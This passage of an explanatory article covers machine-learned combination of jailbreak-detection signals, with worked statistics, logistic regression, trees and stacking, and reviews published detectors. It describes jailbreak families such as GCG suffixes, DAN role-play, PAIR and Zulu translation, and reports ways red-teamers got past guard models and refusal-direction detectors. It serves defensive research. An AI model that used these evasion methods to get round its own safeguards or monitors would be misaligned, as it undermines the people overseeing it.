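# Machine-learned combination of jailbreak-detection signals and its need for labelled attack data

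## Jailbreaks, detection signals and the problem of combining them

A jailbreak detector screens the prompts users send to a large language model and decides whether each one is an attempt to get round the model's restrictions. The simplest kind computes one number from the prompt, called a signal, and raises an alarm when it is too high. Researchers have tried many signals, and each misses attacks that another would catch, so developers often combine several into one decision. A person can write the combining rule by hand. In supervised combination, a learning algorithm derives the rule from prompts already labelled as attack or benign. The resulting rule, called a supervised combiner, can be more detailed than one a person would write. But it depends on labelled attacks, and attackers keep inventing new attacks.

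The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs, such as refusals. "Direct" means that the attacker is the user, rather than a third party who hides instructions in a web page that the model later reads. The definition depends on intent, so a failed jailbreak still counts as one, which matters when labelling data. Undisguised harmful requests are less clear-cut. Strictly speaking, they circumvent nothing, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count them among the prompts that a good detector should flag in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*.

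### Attack families

Jailbreaks made by the same method form an attack family. A few families turn up in nearly every evaluation of a detector, and Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, describe most of them:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is a suffix attack: it appends a string to a harmful request and keeps swapping tokens (words or pieces of words) in that string, guided by the model's gradients, until the model is likely to comply.
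- SAA, also a suffix attack, changes a few random tokens at a time and keeps the change if it makes a first word such as "Sure" more probable.
- Role-play prompts tell the model to answer as a character without rules, the best-known being "Do Anything Now" (DAN).
- PAIR uses a second language model as the attacker, which reads the target's replies and rewrites the prompt until it works. TAP does the same with many candidates at once and discards the weak ones.
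- AutoDAN starts from existing jailbreak templates and evolves them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the text readable. (An unrelated suffix attack has the same name.)
- Zulu attacks translate the request into a language that is rare in safety training. Yi and colleagues cite an experiment in which translation into such languages raised the bypass rate on GPT-4, a model from 2023, from under 1% to 79%.

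Jailbreak prompts can look very different from one another. A GCG suffix is gibberish, an AutoDAN prompt is a long passage of readable English, and a Zulu attack is a request in ordinary Zulu.

### The signals

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under some language model. For a text *x* of *t* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

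where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had probability 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran GPT-2, a small early model, over about 1,400 GCG prompts. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and every genuine attack scored above 200. Their 79 hand-written jailbreaks, however, scored like ordinary text, and some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Code, mathematics, misspellings and foreign languages all push the number up. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same split on a neighbouring problem: a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that writes readable prompts.

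Windowed perplexity averages over short stretches of the prompt, so a long fluent request does not dilute a garbled suffix. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), attacks optimised for low perplexity almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Newer suffix attacks produce fluent-looking text from the start. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) point out in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* that these attacks can match benign prompts on whole-prompt perplexity.

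Prompt length is a poor signal on its own but is useful when combined with perplexity. Suffix attacks are long because they add a string to a complete request, while many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity in Alon and Kamfonas's data were very short. Length does not help distinguish a role-play story from a pasted document.

Linguistic markers are words and phrases that attacks tend to contain, such as the names of weapons or an instruction never to refuse. Checking for them takes little compute, but it often flags harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to make a bomb-shaped cake. The check also misses attacks that are translated or encoded, because they contain none of the listed words.

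A detector can also measure how similar a prompt is to known attacks. It converts the prompt into an embedding, a vector placed so that similar texts are close together, and measures its distance to stored examples. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares prompts with attack and benign prototypes in this way. On two of the paper's benchmarks, the method came within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same embeddings, but only after fine-tuning had moved the embeddings of harmful and benign examples further apart. The method would probably work less well on an attack unlike any stored example.

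Other signals come from inside the protected model. As the model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long vector of numbers, the activations. An activation probe is a small classifier over that vector, in the simplest case

$$p(\text{attack})=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$$

where *h* is the activation vector, *w* and *b* are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A probe can pick up harmful intent under unfamiliar wording, because it works on the model's representation of the text and not on the characters. It costs almost nothing to run, but it needs access to the model's internals.

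Projection on the refusal direction uses the cosine between a prompt's activations and a direction in activation space associated with refusing, so it needs no classifier. An attacker who knows the direction can steer away from it. When Zhang and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes against HiddenDetect, a detector built on this idea, its detection rate dropped to near zero on both models they tried.

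A guard model is a separate language model that classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and its score can be used as a detection signal. It can recognise a fluent attack by its content. NIST warns that guard models are also open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's red-teamers got past its guard models. They scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program so that the model reading prompts would miss it. They also told the protected model to answer in code words, which got the answer past the model reading responses.

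### Thresholds, error rates and data splits

To turn a score into a decision, an operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every prompt that scores above it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Because nearly all traffic is benign, operators usually choose the FPR first, say 1%. They then score a set of benign prompts, called the calibration data, and set the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it. Even at this rate, a service that receives a million benign prompts a day would flag 10,000 of them.

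AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It is convenient for comparing detectors but a bad guide to how many attacks a deployed detector will catch. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a detector from Zhang and colleagues that tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. Against SAA prompts on Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught 11.4% of the attacks at a threshold meant to give a 5% FPR.

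Anything fitted to data also needs to be tested on fresh data. Researchers usually divide the labelled examples into a training set, from which the algorithm learns the rule, a validation set, used to choose settings such as the threshold, and a test set, held back until the end. Alon and Kamfonas split their attacks 50:25:25 and their benign prompts 70:15:15. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues merged the scores of a probe and a guard model and chose the mixing weight on the test set itself. This inflates the result, though probably not by much, as they found equal weights nearly as good. A random split puts every attack family in all three sets, so the test measures performance only on new examples of familiar attacks.

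### Why one signal is not enough

Tehabsim and colleagues ran several detectors separately on the same twelve attack families, with thresholds set on real users' prompts. The results for two of them, windowed perplexity and a linear probe, support combining detectors. The probe was trained on benign prompts and plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. The figures are true-positive rates at a target false-positive rate of 1%.

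| Protected model | Probe, mean of 12 families | Windowed perplexity, mean of 12 families | Probe, SAA only | Windowed perplexity, SAA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36.3% | 17.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.6% | 16.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.6% | 12.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 18.8% | 8.5% | 0% | 25.2% |

The probe is about twice as good as perplexity on average, but it is useless on SAA. Perplexity detects SAA well, but its Llama-2 average over the other eleven families is below 10%. Tolerating more false alarms does not fix the probe's weakness. At a target of 5%, its Llama-2 average rises to 70.5%, but it still catches only 0.2% of SAA. These results come from small open models from 2023 and 2024. The SAA prompts also share one underlying request and differ mostly in the suffix, so the 100% detection rates on SAA rest on little variety. Tehabsim and colleagues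 did not combine the two signals.

Combining signals helps most when they fail on different prompts. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with a probe and guard models. The probe's scores correlated less with a guard model's than two guard models' scores did with each other, and the probe and a guard model together let fewer attacks through than two guard models did.

### Hand-written and learned rules

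The obvious hand-written rules are to flag a prompt if any signal fires, if most of them do, or if all of them do. If three signals each have an FPR of 1% and their false alarms are independent, flagging on any signal gives an FPR of about 3%, a majority vote about 0.03%, and flagging only on all three about 0.0001%. But some attack families can be detected by only one of the three signals, as with perplexity and SAA. The any-signal rule catches these attacks. The other two rules have much lower FPRs but miss them, even though these attacks were the reason for adding the extra signal.

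NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a documentation page for the NeMo Guardrails library, describes an any-signal rule with two checks. One divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags values above 89.79. That ratio is high for long, fluent text, so the check tends to flag role-play stories. On NVIDIA's data it caught 31% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 7.4%. The other check measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of any prompt over 20 words and flags values above 1,845.65. It caught 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks at an FPR of 0.04%. Both thresholds come from labelled attacks. The length threshold is the average ratio among known jailbreaks. The perplexity threshold is the second-lowest value among 50 GCG prompts, apparently the same 50 used in the test, in which case the 49 catches follow from how the threshold was chosen. A hand-written rule therefore still needs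 attack data, though it may need less than a learned one.

The all-signals rule has a further weakness once attackers know about it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) examines a detector that raises an alarm only when every concept it monitors shows up in the activations, so an attacker has to suppress just one concept to evade it.

A learned rule combines the scores themselves rather than yes-or-no votes, so two signals that both fall slightly short of their thresholds can still trigger an alarm together. The simplest form is a weighted sum. Anthropic's production system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the guard model's. More flexible rules can learn that one signal matters only in the presence of another, for instance that high perplexity is suspicious in a long prompt and harmless in a short one. NVIDIA's 20-word minimum is a crude version of the same idea. A person can write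 such rules by hand for two signals, but this becomes impractical with ten. A learned rule, however, depends on its training examples. If they include no suffix attacks, high perplexity will appear mostly in harmless code, and the combiner will give it little weight or even treat it as a sign that a prompt is harmless.

### What counts as a combiner

A combiner takes in a few signals that another program has already computed. Alon and Kamfonas's combiner, for example, uses perplexity and length. A fine-tuned text classifier instead takes in the raw text and learns its own features during training. Most guard models are fine-tuned text classifiers.

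Activation probes lie between the two. They often use the same logistic regression as a combiner, but their inputs are thousands of coordinates with no individual meaning. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would take about 188,000 inputs (46 layers of 4,096 values each). *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) makes the distinction explicit by describing its detector as a linear classifier on the full activation vector "rather than a handcrafted concatenation" of a few projections, which would have made it a combiner.

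The distinction affects how far the evidence applies to combiners, because most published tests on unseen attacks concern probes and text classifiers. A probe with 188,000 weights can fit accidents of the training data far more easily than a combiner with five, so a probe's failures may overstate a combiner's. But a combiner can also have a probe or a guard model among its inputs, and then it inherits that input's failures and its need for labelled data. Zhang and colleagues mark only six of the nineteen earlier detectors they compare as needing no jailbreak examples, so a developer who combines off-the-shelf signals may be relying on labelled attacks before fitting any combiner.

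## How a combiner learns from labelled examples

Fitting a combiner starts with a table that has a row for each prompt, a column for each signal, and a final column recording whether the prompt is an attack. The rows below are invented.

| Prompt | Log perplexity | Length in tokens | Guard-model score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with a garbled suffix | 7.6 | 62 | 0.71 | attack |
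| Harmful request inside a role-play story | 3.1 | 540 | 0.64 | attack |
| Line of code with no explanation | 7.1 | 9 | 0.01 | benign |
| Question about the history of poisons | 3.2 | 25 | 0.68 | benign |
| Pasted annual report | 2.9 | 900 | 0.03 | benign |

No threshold on a single column separates the two attacks from the three benign prompts, but a two-column rule does, by flagging any prompt with more than 50 tokens and a guard-model score above 0.5. A learning algorithm searches for such rules using only the numbers in the table, not the text of the prompts. Many rules would fit five rows, and most of them would fail on new prompts. Far fewer rules fit thousands of rows by accident. The algorithm produces a function that turns a new prompt's signals into one score, to which the operator applies a threshold.

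### The likelihood ratio

Suppose that the developer already knew how often every combination of signal values occurs among attacks and among benign prompts. There would then be a best possible rule, and nothing to learn. It uses the likelihood ratio, which for a set of signal values *s* is

$$\Lambda(s)=\frac{p(s\mid\text{attack})}{p(s\mid\text{benign})}$$

A ratio of 10 means that these values are ten times as common among attacks as among benign prompts. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a result about such ratios, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It implies that, among all rules with a given FPR, flagging the prompts with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest TPR.

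In an invented example, a combiner receives two yes-or-no signals. Signal A, high perplexity, fires on 90% of suffix attacks and 5% of benign prompts. Signal B, a guard model's flag, fires on 50% of suffix attacks and 2% of benign prompts. Within each class, the signals are independent (whether A fires has no bearing on whether B does), so the share of prompts with each combination is the product of the two signals' individual probabilities. For example, both signals fire on 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of attacks and 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of benign prompts.

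| Signals that fire | Share of attacks | Share of benign prompts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 45% | 0.1% | 450 |
| A only | 45% | 4.9% | 9.2 |
| B only | 5% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Neither | 5% | 93.1% | 0.05 |

Flagging a prompt if either signal fires covers the top three rows, for a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 6.9%. Flagging only if both fire gives a TPR of 45% and an FPR of 0.1%. If the operator can tolerate an FPR of up to 5%, the either-signal rule exceeds that limit, while the both-signals rule leaves room to flag many more prompts. The likelihood-ratio rule flags rows from the top of the table down until it reaches the limit. The first two rows add 0.1% and 4.9% to the FPR, exactly 5% together, and contain 90% of the attacks. These are the prompts on which A fires, so at this limit the best rule ignores B.

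The table also shows why the lemma is true. Each row's likelihood ratio is the share of attacks in that row divided by the share of benign prompts in it, so flagging rows with higher ratios catches more attacks for the same rate of false alarms. Any other rule with the same FPR would have to replace some prompts from a row with a higher ratio with prompts from a row with a lower one, and would catch fewer attacks.

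At a budget of 2%, the whole second row no longer fits. Flagging whenever B fires does fit, and it catches 50% of attacks. The lemma's rule catches 62% by flagging the whole first row and using the remaining 1.9% to flag a random 39% of the prompts in the second row. No operator would flag users' prompts at random, but real perplexity is a number rather than a yes or no, so a combiner that receives the number can flag the second-row prompts with the highest perplexity instead. This is a good reason to give a combiner raw scores instead of flags.

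When attacks are rare, a prompt with a high ratio can still be more likely benign than an attack. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the odds that a prompt on which both signals fire is an attack are 450 to 999, a probability of about 31%. The ratios also depend on which attacks the developer counted, so a new attack family would change them.

In practice the developer has to estimate the ratios from labelled examples. With two yes-or-no signals, it is enough to count the prompts in four cells. Ten such signals make 1,024 cells, most of which would contain no attacks at all, and with continuous scores hardly any two prompts share a cell. Learning algorithms get round this by assuming something about the shape of the score. Most of them estimate the probability of an attack instead of the likelihood ratio, but the ranking is the same, because by Bayes' rule

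$$\frac{p(\text{attack}\mid s)}{p(\text{benign}\mid s)}=\Lambda(s)\times\frac{\text{number of attacks}}{\text{number of benign prompts}}$$

and the last factor is the same for every prompt.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression assumes that each signal contributes a fixed amount per unit, whatever the other signals are doing. It has the same form as the simple activation probe described earlier, but its inputs are a few named signals:

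$$p(\text{attack}\mid s)=\sigma(b+w_1s_1+\dots+w_ns_n),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sum inside σ is the log odds of an attack, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), as Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (2025). Higher values of a signal raise these odds if its weight is positive and lower them if its weight is negative. Raising a signal by one unit while the others stay the same multiplies the odds by *e* to the power of its weight.

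In the two-signal example, logistic regression trained on a very large sample with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts would give A a weight of 5.14, B a weight of 3.89, and the constant *b* a value of −2.92. When both signals fire, the sum is 6.11, and *e* to the power of 6.11 is 450, the ratio in the table. The same weights and constant also give the other three ratios, because log odds add when signals are independent within each class. B is stronger evidence than A when it fires (25 times as common among attacks as among benign prompts, against 18 times for A). A still has the larger weight, because the weight measures the difference between firing and not firing, and the absence of A is strong evidence that a prompt is harmless.

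To find the weights, the algorithm minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the predicted probabilities match the labels. Logistic regression uses the cross-entropy loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

Here *N* is the number of labelled prompts, *y* is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign prompt, and *p* is the predicted probability of an attack. An attack with a prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a prediction of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss far more than uncertain ones. The algorithm starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight of signal *j* is the average of (*p* − *y*) times the signal's value. For example, if attacks with high perplexity keep getting predictions that are too low, the weight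 on perplexity goes up.

Developers usually rescale the signals before training, because perplexity can run into the thousands while a guard model's score stays between 0 and 1. Jurafsky and Martin describe the standard method, which subtracts each signal's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Developers also usually add a penalty for large weights, called regularisation. Without it, if some weighted sum of the signals perfectly separates the training attacks from the benign prompts, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the fitted probabilities all end up close to 0 or 1.

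The main limitation of logistic regression is that it only adds up the separate contributions of its signals. It cannot learn, for example, to count perplexity only in long prompts. It scores perplexity and length separately, so a misspelled five-word question can get a high score from perplexity alone, and a very long ordinary document can get one from length alone. A developer can fix this by adding a column that contains the product of the two signals, but Jurafsky and Martin (2024) point out in *Logistic Regression* that somebody has to design such combinations by hand. The number of possible pairs grows from a manageable ten with five signals to 780 with forty.

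### Trees, forests and boosting

Decision trees can find interactions between signals without anyone specifying them in advance. The algorithm tries every possible cut-off on every signal and keeps the split that best separates attacks from benign prompts. It then repeats the search within each resulting group until a stopping rule applies. The final groups are called leaves. A new prompt's score is the share of attacks among the training prompts in the leaf it lands in.

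A tree might first split on whether log perplexity is above 6, and then split only the high-perplexity group on whether the prompt has more than 20 tokens. Length then affects the score only for garbled prompts, which is the interaction that logistic regression could not express. However, a single tree easily fits accidents of its training data. If three prompts end up in a leaf and all three happen to be attacks, every later prompt in that leaf scores 100%. A tree with eight leaves also produces at most eight different scores, so an operator who wants an FPR of 1% may have to choose between 0.2% and 4%.

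A random forest averages many trees. Each tree is fitted to a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, and each split can use only a random subset of the signals. The trees therefore make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in the average, and the average can take many more values than a single tree's score. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) uses a forest of 50 trees, each at most six splits deep. It computes its signals from the protected model's activations. Some are projections on the refusal direction, and others are scores from support vector machines, which are classifiers that can draw a curved boundary between two classes. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which gives 48 inputs. Because of the depth limit, each leaf depends on at most six of these inputs, so a tree cannot model an interaction among more than six.

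Gradient boosting builds trees one after another instead of side by side. Each new tree is small, and the algorithm fits it to the errors that remain after the earlier ones:

$$F_m(s)=F_{m-1}(s)+\eta\,h_m(s)$$

*F* is the running score in log odds, *h* is the new tree, and η is a small number, often about 0.1, that limits the effect of each tree. With the cross-entropy loss, the errors are the differences *y* − *p* between each label and the current prediction. Tree depth again controls the interactions between signals. With single-split trees, the score is a sum of separate contributions from each signal, as in logistic regression, but each contribution can be nonlinear. Trees with two levels of splits can express interactions between pairs of signals.

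Alon and Kamfonas's two-signal combiner uses LightGBM, a popular implementation of gradient boosting. They compared it with a threshold on perplexity alone, using the F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine and gives more weight to the share of attacks caught. The best threshold scored 87.2% on their test set and LightGBM scored 94.2%. They attribute the gain to the interaction between perplexity and length, but they did not try logistic regression on the same two signals, so some of the gain may come simply from adding length.

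Trees and logistic regression also behave differently on extreme values. If a prompt has a higher perplexity than any training prompt, a tree gives it the same score as the most extreme training prompts. Logistic regression extrapolates its linear trend, which is useful if the trend continues and harmful if it doesn't.

### Does the choice of algorithm matter?

Nguyen, Le and colleagues compared seven algorithms on the same signals in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026). In the program they studied, medical students practise on a simulated patient, and a jailbreak is a student's attempt to push the simulation into unsafe, inappropriate or off-task behaviour. Four fine-tuned language models score each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction, and a combiner turns the four scores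 into one decision. The test set had 281 messages from 11 conversations. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

| Algorithm | Jailbreaks caught, of 61 | False alarms, of 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 44 | 32 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 50 | 19 |
| Random forest | 50 | 17 |
| LightGBM | 49 | 22 |
| XGBoost | 51 | 22 |
| Logistic regression | 52 | 22 |
| Naive Bayes | 51 | 19 |

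XGBoost is another implementation of gradient boosting. A fuzzy decision tree replaces hard cut-offs with gradual ones. Naive Bayes multiplies the likelihood ratios of the individual signals as if they were independent. The plain decision tree was clearly the worst. The other algorithms differ by at most three jailbreaks and five false alarms, which is too little to rank them on a test set this small. Nguyen and colleagues infer that a straight boundary nearly separates the two classes in their data. If so, there would be few interactions for a forest to model. They ran every algorithm with its default settings, and tuning might have helped the more flexible ones.

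This is direct evidence about combiners of a few named signals, but each of the four signals was designed to rise or fall steadily with bad behaviour. Perplexity doesn't behave this way, because its meaning depends on the length and kind of text. Logistic regression is probably a good default when the inputs are mostly classifier scores, and trees help more when the inputs include raw measurements such as perplexity and length. Either way, logistic regression with a few hand-picked products of inputs is worth trying as a baseline to see whether trees improve on it.

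### Correlated signals

A second guard model that flags exactly the same prompts as the first adds no information, but a combiner that treats the two as independent counts the same evidence twice. In the two-signal example, if the developer adds signal C, an exact copy of B, and multiplies the likelihood ratios of A, B and C as naive Bayes does, B's likelihood ratio enters the product twice.

| Signals that fire | Correct ratio | Ratio with B counted twice |
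|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 450 | 11,250 |
| A only | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| B and C only | 2.6 | 66 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The two middle rows have changed places. With an FPR budget of 5%, the operator now flags only the prompts on which B and C fire, which gives an FPR of 2% and catches 50% of the attacks. The prompts on which only A fires come next, but adding them would raise the FPR to 6.9%. An extra signal that adds no information has therefore cut the TPR from 90% to 50%.

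Logistic regression avoids this because it fits all the weights together. With two identical columns, it divides the weight between them, as Jurafsky and Martin note in the 2024 chapter. In the example, B and C might get 1.95 each instead of 3.89 for B alone, and every prompt's score would stay the same. The individual weights are then hard to interpret, because a low weight may only mean that another column carries the same information. Trees and boosting also mostly avoid the problem, because after a split on B, a split on C separates nothing further.

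Double counting doesn't always do much harm. Naive Bayes did about as well as logistic regression in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, and Jurafsky and Martin say that it often makes the right decision even when its probabilities are wrong. It can also be the better choice on very small datasets.

Double counting happens when signals correlate within a class, meaning among attacks alone or among benign prompts alone. Any two useful signals correlate across a whole dataset because both tend to be higher on attacks, and this is harmless. However, two guard models trained on similar data may both score the same innocent questions about poisons too high. The second model's high score is then much weaker evidence than it appears. A developer can check for this by computing the correlations separately for attacks and for benign prompts.

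A new signal can also contribute less when it correlates with existing ones, even if the combiner weighs it correctly. For example, *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* describes three ways of adding structural features to a classifier trained on text embeddings. The gains were modest and varied between datasets, and none of the three was consistently the best, apparently because the embeddings already contained most of the same information.

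Goren and colleagues tested how much each of their two kinds of signal contributes by fitting a forest to each kind alone and to both together. Both kinds come from the same model's activations, so they might overlap a lot. The figures are attack success rates, the share of harmful prompts that still produced a harmful answer, so lower is better.

| Protected model and test prompts | Refusal direction only | Support vector machines only | Both |
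|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, malware requests | 89% | 33% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, malware requests | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-12B, malware requests | 21% | 26% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompts that say to ignore earlier instructions | 54% | 37% | 40% |

Combining helped a lot on Qwen, a very small model, and helped with malware requests to Gemma, but in the other two rows it did slightly worse than the support vector machines alone. There was little to improve on Llama, where only 9% of the malware requests succeeded even without a detector. These results suggest that two signals from the same source can still complement each other, but that a developer has to measure this for each protected model.

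### When a signal is itself a trained classifier

A combiner can rely too heavily on an activation probe or a fine-tuned guard model if it learns from the same labelled examples that the probe or guard model was trained on. Suppose a probe has memorised its training set, so that it scores every attack there as 1 and every benign prompt as 0. Its scores then match the labels exactly in the combiner's training data, so the combiner gives the probe all the weight and perplexity none. If the probe catches only 60% of attacks among new prompts, the combiner catches the same 60% and misses suffix attacks that perplexity would have exposed.

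The remedy belongs to a technique known as stacking, or stacked generalisation, in which one model learns to combine the outputs of others. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert introduced it in 1992. The combiner learns from out-of-fold predictions, meaning scores that the probe gave to prompts outside its training data. With five folds, the procedure is:

1. Divide the labelled examples into five equal parts.
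2. Train the probe on four parts and use it to score the fifth.
3. Repeat this until each part has had its turn, so that every prompt has a score from a probe that did not train on it.
4. Fit the combiner to these scores together with the other signals.
5. Train the probe once more on all five parts, and deploy this version with the combiner.

The out-of-fold scores contain about as many mistakes as the probe will make on similar new prompts, so the combiner learns a realistic weight for the probe. Goren and colleagues used five folds to produce their support vector machines' scores this way. They also built a separate dataset, with none of the same prompts, to fit the forest.

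Nguyen and colleagues used the same 147 conversations to train their four scoring models and their combiners, and they do not mention using out-of-fold scores. If they did not, the combiners learned from scores that were more accurate than those on new conversations. All seven algorithms were one to five percentage points less accurate on the test set than in cross-validation, but with only 281 test messages, this drop could have other causes.

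The folds also have to keep related prompts together. Alon and Kamfonas generated their GCG attacks from 67 harmful requests, using about 20 suffixes for each. A random split would put versions of the same request in every fold, and a probe could recognise the request instead of the attack. Its out-of-fold scores would still overstate how well it detects attacks. Assigning whole requests to folds avoids this, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they assigned whole conversations to either training or testing.

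*Issues in Stacked Generalization* (Ting and Witten, 2011) compared combiners for stacking three classifiers on ten datasets, none about jailbreaks. A linear combiner that received the classifiers' probabilities had a lower error rate than the best single classifier on nine datasets and tied on the tenth. It lost much of this advantage when it received only the classifiers' final decisions. A decision-tree combiner did worse than the best single classifier on seven datasets, even with probabilities as input. The linear combiner's gains were statistically significant only on the four largest datasets, which had over 3,000 examples each, so a developer with a few hundred labelled attacks shouldn't expect much from stacking. Ting and Witten also found that forbidding negative weights barely changed the error rate but made the weights easier to interpret.

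Some theory supports the preference for simple combiners. *Accurate cancer phenotype prediction with AKLIMATE*, a genomics paper that uses stacking, summarises the result that, if the loss is bounded, a stacked combiner is guaranteed to do as well as its best input once there is enough data. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, but attackers have every reason to use attacks that differ from those data.

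Standard software works in much the same way. The *StackingClassifier* in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, uses logistic regression and five folds by default. It also accepts classifiers that are already trained, but its documentation warns of "a very high risk of overfitting" if they learned from the same data as the combiner. A downloaded guard model is usually used already trained, because retraining it five times is impractical or impossible. The developer then needs labelled examples that the guard model has never seen. Public jailbreak collections are a poor choice, since the guard model's publisher may have trained it on them without saying so. Prompts written or collected after the guard model's release are safer.

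## Combiners that have been built and tested

Three published detectors learn from labelled examples how to combine a few signals. One uses perplexity and length, another uses readings of the protected model's activations, and the third uses ratings of a message's tone and relevance. A fourth detector, Anthropic's production system, multiplies the scores of a probe and a guard model by fixed weights and adds the results.

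| Detector | Signals | Learned from labelled examples | Set by the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon and Kamfonas | Perplexity, length | Combining rule, threshold | Relative cost of missed attacks and false alarms |
| Goren and colleagues | Refusal-direction projections, support vector machine scores | Both kinds of signal, combining rule, threshold | Size of the forest, relative cost of missed attacks and false alarms |
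| Nguyen and colleagues | Four ratings of each message | Models that produce the ratings, combining rule | The four rating scales |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Probe score, guard-model score | Probe, guard model | Weights of the two scores, threshold for calling the guard model |

### Perplexity and prompt length

Alon and Kamfonas built the simplest of these combiners in 2023 by training LightGBM on perplexity and length. Their labelled attacks were 1,407 GCG prompts, which took 50 hours to generate on one high-end graphics processor, and 79 jailbreaks that people wrote for GPT-4. Two thirds of the about 175,000 benign prompts came from a single collection of chatbot instructions. The rest were mainly reading passages with questions, reasoning problems, requests about Python code and the human side of conversations with GPT-4.

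The threshold is the one that gave the highest F2 score on the validation set. In terms of counts, this score is

$$F_2=\frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP+4\,FN+FP}$$

where *TP* is the number of attacks caught, *FN* the number missed and *FP* the number of false alarms. A missed attack counts four times as much as a false alarm in the denominator, which suits an operator who would rather annoy a few users than let an attack through.

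On the test set, the combiner caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks and none of the 23 hand-written jailbreaks. (In the text, Alon and Kamfonas attribute every miss to the hand-written prompts, but their table also lists four missed suffix attacks.) The combiner's F2 score was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a plain perplexity threshold of 1,000 and 83.3% for a threshold of 400. Alon and Kamfonas also give each score without the hand-written jailbreaks. Apart from the 355, the counts below of attacks caught and false alarms raised are estimates based on each rule's two scores.

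| Rule | Suffix attacks caught, of 359 | False alarms, of about 26,000 benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | Nearly all | About 260 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | About 335 | About 50 |
| LightGBM on perplexity and length | 355 | About 1 |

With perplexity alone, the operator has to choose between a lower threshold, which raises false alarms on 1% of benign prompts, and a higher one, which misses about two dozen attacks. A combiner that also uses prompt length catches almost as many attacks as the lower threshold and raises almost no false alarms, because it can ignore short prompts with high perplexity.

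Alon and Kamfonas pooled both kinds of attack before splitting the data, so LightGBM was trained on around 40 hand-written jailbreaks labelled as attacks. It still detected none of the 23 in the test set, because hand-written jailbreaks have the same perplexities and lengths as ordinary prompts. Harmless prompts vastly outnumber them at those values, and a rule that flagged the jailbreaks would flag the harmless prompts too. More labelled jailbreaks of this kind would probably have made little difference without another signal to distinguish them.

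The combiner did well on suffix attacks, but the test was narrow. The same program generated every suffix, using its default settings and targeting one small model, Vicuna-7B. Alon and Kamfonas suggest that the combiner might also catch suffixes from other search methods, or prompts written in ciphers, but they did not test either. They also acknowledge that their benign prompts do not reflect the full range of what people send to chatbots. Perplexity was undefined for some one-word messages, such as "Hi" and "Continue". Users often send such messages, so a deployed combiner would need a rule for missing values.

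### Readings of the model's activations

AlignTree, which Goren and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, takes all its signals from the protected model's activations. Deriving these signals also requires labelled data, so building the detector takes two rounds of training.

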